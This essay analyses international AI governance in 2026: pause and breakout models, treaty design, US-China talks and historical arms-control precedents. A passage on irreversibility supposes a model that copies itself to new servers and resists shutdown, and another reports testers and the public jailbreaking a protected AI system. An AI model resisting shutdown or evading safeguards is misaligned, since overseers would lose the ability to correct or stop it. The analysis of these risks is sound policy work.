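Equal rivals face the trust dilemma when they judge disaster to be between 0.8 and 2.2 times as bad as victory is good, because each will pause only if it expects the other to. A state that is well ahead has little to gain by rushing, while the follower keeps racing until it judges disaster to be almost twice as bad as victory is good. Anyone who thinks extinction is a real possibility would put the ratio far above all these thresholds, and the obstacle is that governments may not believe extinction is a real possibility.

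Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite the Bletchley Declaration and the founding of AI safety institutes. The later record is mixed because the United States revoked its 2023 order on AI safety and the institutes' network removed "safety" from its name.

These games also fit managed development better than a long halt. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will certainly build human-level general AI. In Roussel and colleagues' game, a state that pauses can still win, and more safely. The leader finds it easy to pause because it still expects to win, which it would not expect under a halt lasting decades.

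Real governments are also less consistent than the states in these models. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer long-term policy. Governments' beliefs can also change during negotiations. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* describes how the EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation and almost failed once political leaders realised how important AI was. Even if a treaty suits every government's estimates of p and G today, those estimates might change so much that no government still wants it when it is ready to sign.

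### Catching a cheat in time

A penalty deters only if it comes before the cheat has won. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which either of two states can secretly resume development. In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If a cheat is caught in time, the other state resumes development too and both end up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of timely detection is at least:

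(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

That standard is easy to meet and is enough for deterrence, but it provides poor safety because a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Detecting a violation in time becomes harder as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that each side's computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, even though neither is training better models. At the start, a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to overtake a paused leader in secret, because it could no longer learn from the leader's new work. After two years, it would need less than six months. Faster inspections would be more expensive, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the two states were willing to pay. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last about 32 months. If capacity doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last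 only 11 months.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The direction of the result is more reliable, and it is a good argument for limiting chip production during a pause, as the MIRI draft would allow. It also suggests that close rivals will find it harder to agree. A follower with as many chips as the leader would overtake in 4.4 months, which is too little time for Gan's agreement to begin unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

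Great danger can undermine deterrence if the only punishment is to resume the race. When Gan assumes an 80% chance that an all-out race ends in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than resume racing in response to a breakout, and the follower knows it. After about six months of safety research, the race becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible. Penalties that don't restart the race, such as taking away the cheater's chips, avoid this problem.

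### What each governance model asks of states

A halt requires states to give up a large G. They would comply only if they shared a strong fear of the technology or had verification good enough to make cheating unattractive, and they would probably need some of both.

Common standards require states to give up much less than a halt does. Suppose that skipping a shared safety test gains a state 1 instead of 10, and adds half a percentage point to the risk of a loss of 100. The expected loss is then 0.5, so an expected penalty of just over 0.5 is enough to make compliance the better choice. That is about a tenth of the penalty needed for the halt at p = 5%, but compliance also removes only a tenth as much risk. These numbers are illustrative too. A test that reliably stopped dangerous models would reduce the risk more, but it would sometimes force a state to give up a valuable model.

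Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes something in between. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which work to slow or pause when the signs appear. Wagman, who used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, thinks perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice. Such an agreement would be easier to sign than an immediate halt, because neither side gives up much until the signs appear. But G may be largest at that point, because both states will be closer to a decisive advantage.

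### Depth against participation

The economist Scott Barrett (2000) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* why negotiators often have to choose between a demanding treaty and one that many states join. No world government can enforce a treaty, so every member must find it worthwhile to stay. A more demanding treaty makes it more tempting to stay out or cheat, so a larger punishment is needed to bring states in. But punishment also hurts the states that impose it. For example, a country that stops trading with an outsider loses a customer. Beyond some point, the punishment would hurt those states so much that nobody believes they would carry it out. As a result, cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good.

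Barrett thinks scholars who debate whether states comply with treaties tend to neglect participation. A state that dislikes its obligations can usually give notice and leave. If other states can credibly threaten a punishment severe enough to keep it in, they can also deter it from breaking the rules, because it would gain less from most violations than from leaving.

In a later paper, Barrett shows that countries often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty, in which many countries each commit to a little, than with a "narrow but deep" one, in which a few commit to a lot. This is encouraging for common testing standards, since each country that adopts them leaves developers one fewer place to avoid them. It is less encouraging for a halt, because a shallow treaty would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and a deep treaty among a few states would leave the others free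 to build one.

A halt therefore needs both depth and participation, at least among the few states now capable of frontier development. Barrett finds that full cooperation is much easier to sustain between two countries than among three or more, so starting with the United States and China would be close to the easiest case. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or pushed by sanctions. That is plausible while the two countries dominate AI, but less so as chips and methods spread.

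A treaty can sometimes combine deep commitments with broad participation. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the two conflict only when all members must adopt identical policies. Testing standards could be stricter for countries with frontier developers than for countries without them. A training cap leaves less room for such differences, because a high limit for one country would defeat the purpose of low limits for the rest. Members could still contribute different amounts of money or accept different numbers of inspectors.

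### The United States and China in 2026

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in performance at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned China Daily put the gap at about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But in November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

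The figures don't contradict each other outright, because a few points on a benchmark can represent many months of work. In both Gan's main example and Scher's estimate of how long China would need to catch up, the gap is around six months, within the range these reports suggest.

The gap in computing capacity is much wider. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It expects worldwide spending on clusters to reach almost $1 trillion in 2026. The largest American technology companies are expected to spend about $670 billion of that, which is about 2% of US GDP.

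The United States would therefore lose more from a freeze. Much of its companies' investment depends on selling better models, and the country could no longer use its advantage in chips to train them. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian states would otherwise shape the rules for AI and use the best models for repression. If China also kept to the freeze, it wouldn't pull ahead, but the United States would lose the main way it hopes to keep its lead.

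China would give up the chance to overtake. How much that matters depends on what its leaders expect. If they believe the 3% figure, they may think they are about to draw level and have little reason to stop. If they instead expect the chip shortage to put them further behind, a freeze would protect them from that. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to make practical use of AI and are not aiming for human-level general AI. If that is right, China would give up relatively little under a treaty that left existing applications alone.

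China would lose less from a freeze than the United States would, but it might be more tempted to cheat after signing. In Roussel's model, the follower has the higher thresholds because it can gain more by cheating while the leader stands still. A narrower gap between the two countries would reduce what Washington gives up by signing, but it would also leave both sides less time to respond to a breakout.

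### What earlier treaties show

**The Baruch Plan.** In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, with inspections and no veto over punishments. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The plan resembles a shutdown treaty with a single joint laboratory, and its failure shows how hard it is to persuade a follower to stop while the leader still has its advantage. But only the United States had the bomb in 1946, while the United States and China both already have advanced AI. Each side also had less reason to fear its own program, because nobody expected a bomb to escape its owner's control.

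The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Leicht argues that this became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. In the model's terms, G had fallen. The treaty resembles a compute cap and had a similar weakness, because it didn't limit the number of cruisers and the navies kept competing in those. The unequal ratio also shows that a deep treaty can set different limits for different members, although Japan resented its share and left in the 1930s. The analogy fails on speed, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that rivals could watch, while a state that seized its own data centres could exceed a training cap within hours.

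The **Non-Proliferation Treaty** of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the others promised not to acquire any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. IAEA inspectors check that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. About 190 states have joined, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. But the inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. The treaty combines the two governance models by banning weapons for most members and supervising civilian use. Controls on supply might work even better for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the controlled nuclear goods, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. The main difference is that the nuclear treaty exempted the leading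 powers from its ban, while an AI halt would have to bind the leaders, who have the most to give up.

The **Biological Weapons Convention** has banned an entire class of weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate, so d was close to zero from the start. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The Soviet Union saw more to gain from them, and after signing the convention it secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The convention is a shutdown treaty without verification, and its history is a strong warning against signing another. The comparison is too pessimistic for large training runs, because inspectors can count the chips, but it fits banned AI research much better.

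Since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has combined a ban with an inspectorate that also visits civilian chemical plants. Its members finished destroying their declared weapons, more than 70,000 tonnes, in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, so inspection has not guaranteed compliance. The ban resembles a shutdown treaty, while the supervision of a lawful industry resembles managed development. The convention shows that inspectors can work inside commercial plants without closing them. But the major powers had better weapons and gave up little of military value. Chemical companies could also keep selling nearly everything they made, whereas a halt to frontier AI would restrict the product itself.

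In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they later tightened this to an almost complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Barrett attributes much of this to the protocol's ban on trading these chemicals with outsiders. The threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out, since they feared that production would otherwise move abroad. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, and when Russia threatened to miss its targets, the others successfully used the threat of trade restrictions. The protocol's aim resembles that of a shutdown treaty, but it began with a moderate commitment and deepened, as supporters of governing up hope common standards will. A ban on selling chips to outsiders could give states a similar reason to join an AI agreement. The analogy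 is weaker on cheating. Manufacturers could replace the banned chemicals, and a country that secretly kept using them gained no power over its neighbours and did only slight damage to the ozone layer, whereas one secret superintelligence project could defeat the purpose of a halt.

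## Who could tighten, relax or end the rules

The members of the Montreal Protocol tightened it as they learned more about the ozone layer. An AI agreement would have to change much faster, because better algorithms can weaken a compute cap within a few years. It would also need a way to loosen its limits if safety research succeeds. Governments would therefore have to agree on who may change the rules.

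### Who decides

Scher and colleagues give nearly every important decision to an executive council whose only members at first are the United States and China. The council sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of the technical body and can amend the treaty. Its members pay the regular costs. Other countries can suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join council discussions by invitation, but they have no vote. An amendment takes effect once the United States and China agree on it.

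The main argument for a small council is that it can act quickly. Scher and colleagues expect it to admit other countries with leverage over AI, and they accept that major powers will join only if the terms suit them. Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues would copy Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

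In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either country can block approval. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. If a new method cut the compute needed for a given capability to a tenth, the technical body could lower the cap at once. But if one country objected, the old cap would return after 30 days and permit far more capable models than the negotiators intended.

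Giving all members a say has different drawbacks. Under Miotti's treaty, they would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think thresholds may need revising every couple of months, which would be difficult for a large conference. Majority voting, as in the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, would avoid deadlock. But the United States or China could then lose a vote about its most valuable industry, so both would have more reason to stay out of the treaty.

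Scholefield and colleagues prefer a network of AI safety institutes, which could respond to test results faster than diplomats could. However, the institutes belong to governments, and the present network does not include China, so a Chinese developer would have little reason to obey an order from the network to pause.

### The danger of abuse

Critics of a halt worry that it would help authoritarian governments. A government could misuse the monitoring powers in the MIRI draft, for example by classifying a critic's work as banned research. Inspectors could interview researchers, but a researcher's own government may supervise the interview. The stated purpose of this supervision is to prevent misconduct, but it could also frighten the researcher into silence. Anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families would offer some protection.

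Countries outside the council would also be at a disadvantage. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, but other members have no equivalent right. Since American and Chinese inspectors must both approve medium-sized training runs, either country could hold up a Brazilian university's language model for commercial reasons and call it a safety measure.

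Scher and colleagues reply that power would become far more concentrated without a treaty, because the few people who controlled a superintelligence would face little public oversight. A halt would give governments time to create institutions that could prevent this. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear sites, restricts nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. To limit abuse, they suggest shared control between countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

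This reply is convincing if superintelligence is close and would obey its owners. If it is decades away, people would live under the monitoring all that time to prevent something that might never have happened. The examples of existing government powers show that such monitoring is possible, but not that governments would use it fairly. Scher and colleagues also compare their treaty with a race that has hardly any oversight. Managed development would provide some oversight without tracking researchers, although it would leave more power with the companies.

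### How earlier treaties handled their own end

Finke looked for guidance in eight cases, covering agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies what members must achieve before the treaty ends. They mostly set out how a state can leave while the problem remains unsolved.

Several governments have withdrawn from treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. It has also left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and given notice again. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and withdrew in 2003. Many members still don't recognise that withdrawal. These governments left because they no longer thought membership served their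 interests, and governments could easily come to think the same about an AI treaty.

Negotiators could leave out an exit clause, as the founders of the United Nations did in its Charter. Under general treaty law, the members could still end the agreement if they all consented. A state might also have grounds to leave after a fundamental change that nobody had foreseen. Finke thinks such a change would occur if a non-member gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

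### What a good relaxation condition needs

Finke proposes that the members raise the compute cap in steps as they meet agreed conditions, and judges each possible condition by four criteria, here in order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to manipulate the result.
- **Sovereignty:** members keep a plausible way out if their assessment changes.
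- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition holds.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

The order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic benefits from it.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
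| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgement, and the high mark for verifying an absence of incidents seems generous. Finke acknowledges that people may disagree about whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the halt could also cause incidents deliberately. A few years without incidents under a cap would be weak evidence that development without a cap was safe.

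A fixed time limit is easy to check, but it isn't tied to the level of risk. Companies that expected the rules to lapse could spend the final year preparing to train much larger models, and could lobby against renewal.

Preparedness covers both technical safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. Finke rates only this condition highly for accuracy, but it is hard to measure. In a 2025 experiment that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none found an approach that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the first result had been the condition for relaxing a treaty, officials would have relaxed it too soon.

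Governments could ask a panel of experts to decide instead. The panel might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. But some governments might care more about unemployment than the panel does, or accept more risk, and would be reluctant to let it decide for them. The panel could answer narrower questions more reliably, such as whether researchers can explain a model's outputs in concepts people understand. A reassuring answer to one such question would not rule out other dangers, though.

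### A five-year halt or an open-ended one

Nobody knows how to write an accurate condition yet, so Finke recommends restricting development first and choosing the condition later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

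The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before settling on any limits. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Finke would impose the restrictions from the start because AI develops much faster than ozone damage. The five years would also show how a cap affects safety research, which may depend on access to strong models.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty of unlimited duration. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but could still be too short to solve the alignment problem. They suggest several conditions for lifting the limits:

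- Alignment researchers have a record of solving problems that goes back years.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- A global, monitored project carries out further development with caution.

Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are tied more closely to the danger than a date is, but they leave much more to argue about. The draft doesn't specify how many years of success are enough or which experts must agree, and the article on duration doesn't include the conditions. In practice, the American and Chinese governments would decide when to lift the limits. As Finke points out, requiring a global project would also let any state whose participation is necessary keep the halt in force by refusing to join.

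| | Finke's proposal | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Who sets the conditions | A new organisation proposes them and the members agree | The executive council decides |
| Result of a deadlock | The agreement ends | The existing limits remain |
| Notice before withdrawal | 4 months | 12 months |

The most important difference may be what happens in a deadlock. Under Finke's proposal, a government that wanted to resume development could block agreement and wait for the treaty to expire. Under the MIRI draft, a government content with the halt could prolong it for as long as it liked, even after most experts thought development was safe.

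The notice periods differ because they protect different parties. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty obtaining enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starting to build a data centre. Members need to be free to respond before that country catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke sets the notice period at the same length. That is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile for the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

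Four months would be hard to justify under a cap as low as MIRI's. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. A site with only 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach MIRI's cap in about four weeks, and would probably be much quicker to build than a frontier data centre.

The MIRI draft's longer notice period is meant to protect the countries that stay, since the departing state must give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during it. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. But they note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a great power would be harder to restrain.

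A halt might also end because leaders lose confidence in it. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret foreign project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### How managed development could become a halt

Scholefield and colleagues call their proposal a conditional treaty because development above a compute threshold may continue only while the risk remains acceptable. If the AI safety institutes that oversee the audits judged every new frontier model too dangerous, the treaty would produce a general halt, with no need to negotiate another treaty.

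The weak point is the evidence available to an institute. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. An institute might therefore have to stop a valuable model on suspicion, or let it continue because nobody could prove it was dangerous. An institute funded by a government eager for growth might also hesitate to use its power.

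The MIRI draft includes a more gradual route. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against targets such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate binding limits and test ways to check chip use only after these steps. The full treaty would follow, and the world would use the halt to prepare for the safe development of superintelligence.

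Most supporters of managed development could accept the declarations, reports and hotlines. These steps would also let rivals practise checking each other's statements before they risked anything important. But the plan doesn't specify what would move governments from one stage to the next, so they could stop at the exchange of reports and never agree on limits. Scher and colleagues present the plan as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation.

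Negotiating a treaty could also take too long. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In the summer, the forecaster among them who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. A forecast that changes this much within months is not a firm basis for a treaty timetable, but governments can't assume they have nine years.

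### Amodei's plan and how much time it would buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and roughly the same access for evaluators as for employees. The government could block a model's release, its use inside the company or a frontier training run if the risk to the public were unacceptable. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

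The plan would also slow the use of AI to build better AI. After finishing a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Still, a government with the power to block training could impose a national halt one model at a time. A government that could extend the waiting period indefinitely could also stop developers from using their best models for research. These powers would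 not bind foreign developers. Amodei also supports coordination with China and welcomes American steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which resembles an early stage of the MIRI plan.

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues while training is on hold. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, so the delay could still help if the company uses the time well.

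A waiting period would do more. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and the table compares it with the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require. The estimates for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
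|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because developers can continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. The delay estimates all rely on models from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

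In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make models more capable, and that auditors check how they use their chips. They roughly estimate that starting this in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. They don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, and would use it to establish something more durable, such as the MIRI treaty.

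OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on common limits and keep to them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements made after initial training. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could manipulate the score. But a milestone would at least give developers something to work towards, which a waiting period doesn't.

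Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably needs an international agreement. Someone who expects researchers to solve the safety problem within a year or two would have much less reason to go beyond national law.

### Whether waiting could remove the choice

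Managed development is less attractive if governments lose the ability to halt AI while they wait for better evidence. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 ways this could happen and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Examples | How reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread too widely to track; operators evade monitoring | Mostly difficult |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; training across many small sites | Difficult or almost impossible |
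| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, or its weights become public | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society depends on AI; companies gain influence; states refuse inspections | Reversible or difficult |

The argument is strongest for dangerous models, because governments can't verify that every copy is gone. If a model could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, removing it might require extraordinary measures. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and even these might fail.

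Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could greatly help developers build a directly harmful one, and judges that existing systems do not meet this standard. That judgement is becoming harder to defend. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If current models do meet the standard, a halt would need controls on inference as well as training, and users would lose much more than the MIRI draft assumes.

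The political pathways make a less convincing case for urgency. Companies may gain influence and people may come to depend on AI, but Barnett acknowledges that job losses and misuse could turn the public against further development. Leaders who reject inspections today might accept them after a serious incident. Agreement on a halt could therefore become more likely, even as enforcing it becomes harder.

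Nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so Barnett recommends acting early. The same reasoning would have applied five years ago and will probably apply next year. It supports some precaution, but governments can't use it to decide how much to give up now.

Barnett recommends measures well short of a halt: tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing monitoring technology, learning what new models can do, and talking to China. Barnett thinks these measures would cost relatively little. Some could have unwelcome effects, though. Selling small buyers remote access instead of chips would make hardware easier to track but would also strengthen large cloud companies, and Barnett considers the growing influence of AI companies a threat to future restraint. Export controls would keep chipmaking concentrated for a while, but Belfield warns that they can push rivals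 to build their own supply chains.

An immediate halt would have far greater downsides. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and Scher and colleagues also expect costs for industry and financial markets. Governments can reverse some of these losses more easily than they can recall a dangerous model, since developers could resume training within weeks if the chips remained available. But resuming would not help people who died while medical progress was delayed, and monitoring powers might outlast the reason for them.

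The risk of acting early also depends on how governments can later end the rules. A government that doubts the danger would risk less by signing Finke's five-year agreement than by signing a permanent one that its main rival could refuse to end.

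## What governments, companies and the public have supported so far

By early December 2026, governments had supported shared tests, incident reports and further talks, mostly in non-binding statements. No two governments had agreed to limit the training of frontier models, and none had faced a choice between a five-year halt and a permanent one. Campaigners and much of the public wanted stronger measures than governments had supported.

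Speeches are weak evidence of what a government would sign. Its commitments are better evidence, as are the actions it took on chips and its own companies in the same weeks.

### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and each meeting produced something on AI. Officials expected them to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

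| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| China, 13–15 May | Their governments would hold talks on AI | Topics, participants and dates |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A channel for AI incidents, and another round of talks in November | How the channel would work |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | By the American account, humans must be involved in major military decisions | How either side would apply this |

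The US and Chinese governments had not formally discussed the risks of AI since May 2024, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In May 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue, but settled little else. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's announcement, which appears in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a goal both countries can share without accepting any limit on themselves. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, seemed to want the talks to go further, and spoke of checking the brakes before setting off.

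Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they seem to have started after about four months. In late September, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place during a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials are better placed to discuss chips than to agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

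At the September summit, Trump and Xi spoke publicly together for the first time about warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi wanted its development to be "always under human control", as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports. The practical result was the incident channel. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working-level contacts were worthwhile.

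The American and Chinese governments published separate texts that give the talks different names. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American name as "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese name as "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating about ASI. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), yet the Chinese text doesn't use it. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason for caution about any result that only one side has described.

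The channel is still the most concrete commitment from the three meetings. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, had warned in May that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A direct line could help prevent that. Scher and colleagues also include such a line among the early steps towards a treaty, but setting one up doesn't commit anyone to the later steps.

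### What the November talks produced

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent predicted that the United States and China would exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Such an exchange is closer to the core of managed development. Because China is outside the network of AI safety institutes, it would also have connected the two largest groups of frontier developers for the first time. By early December, there was no public sign that the exchange had produced a shared test or a list of methods.

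In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go beyond President Joe Biden's November 2024 agreement with Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes.

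The new understanding is much vaguer than the old one, which covered a distinct act, launching a nuclear weapon. A "major" operation could be almost anything, and a human who approves a machine's plan in two seconds is arguably involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It also concerns what armies do with finished systems, so it supports neither a cap on training nor common tests for developers.

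### Robust regulation or globalist regulation

At the Asia-Pacific leaders' session in Shenzhen, Trump described AI as almost completely good but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. He then opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on the White House press pool. Two other reports give the word as "globalist" rather than "robust": Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* and Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), which cites CBS News.

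The version opposing robust regulation would rule out strict rules of any kind, including American ones, while the version opposing globalist regulation would rule out a shutdown treaty and an international agency with real powers but leave Washington free to restrain its own companies. The second version fits the rest of the record somewhat better. At the UN in September, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and in June his administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

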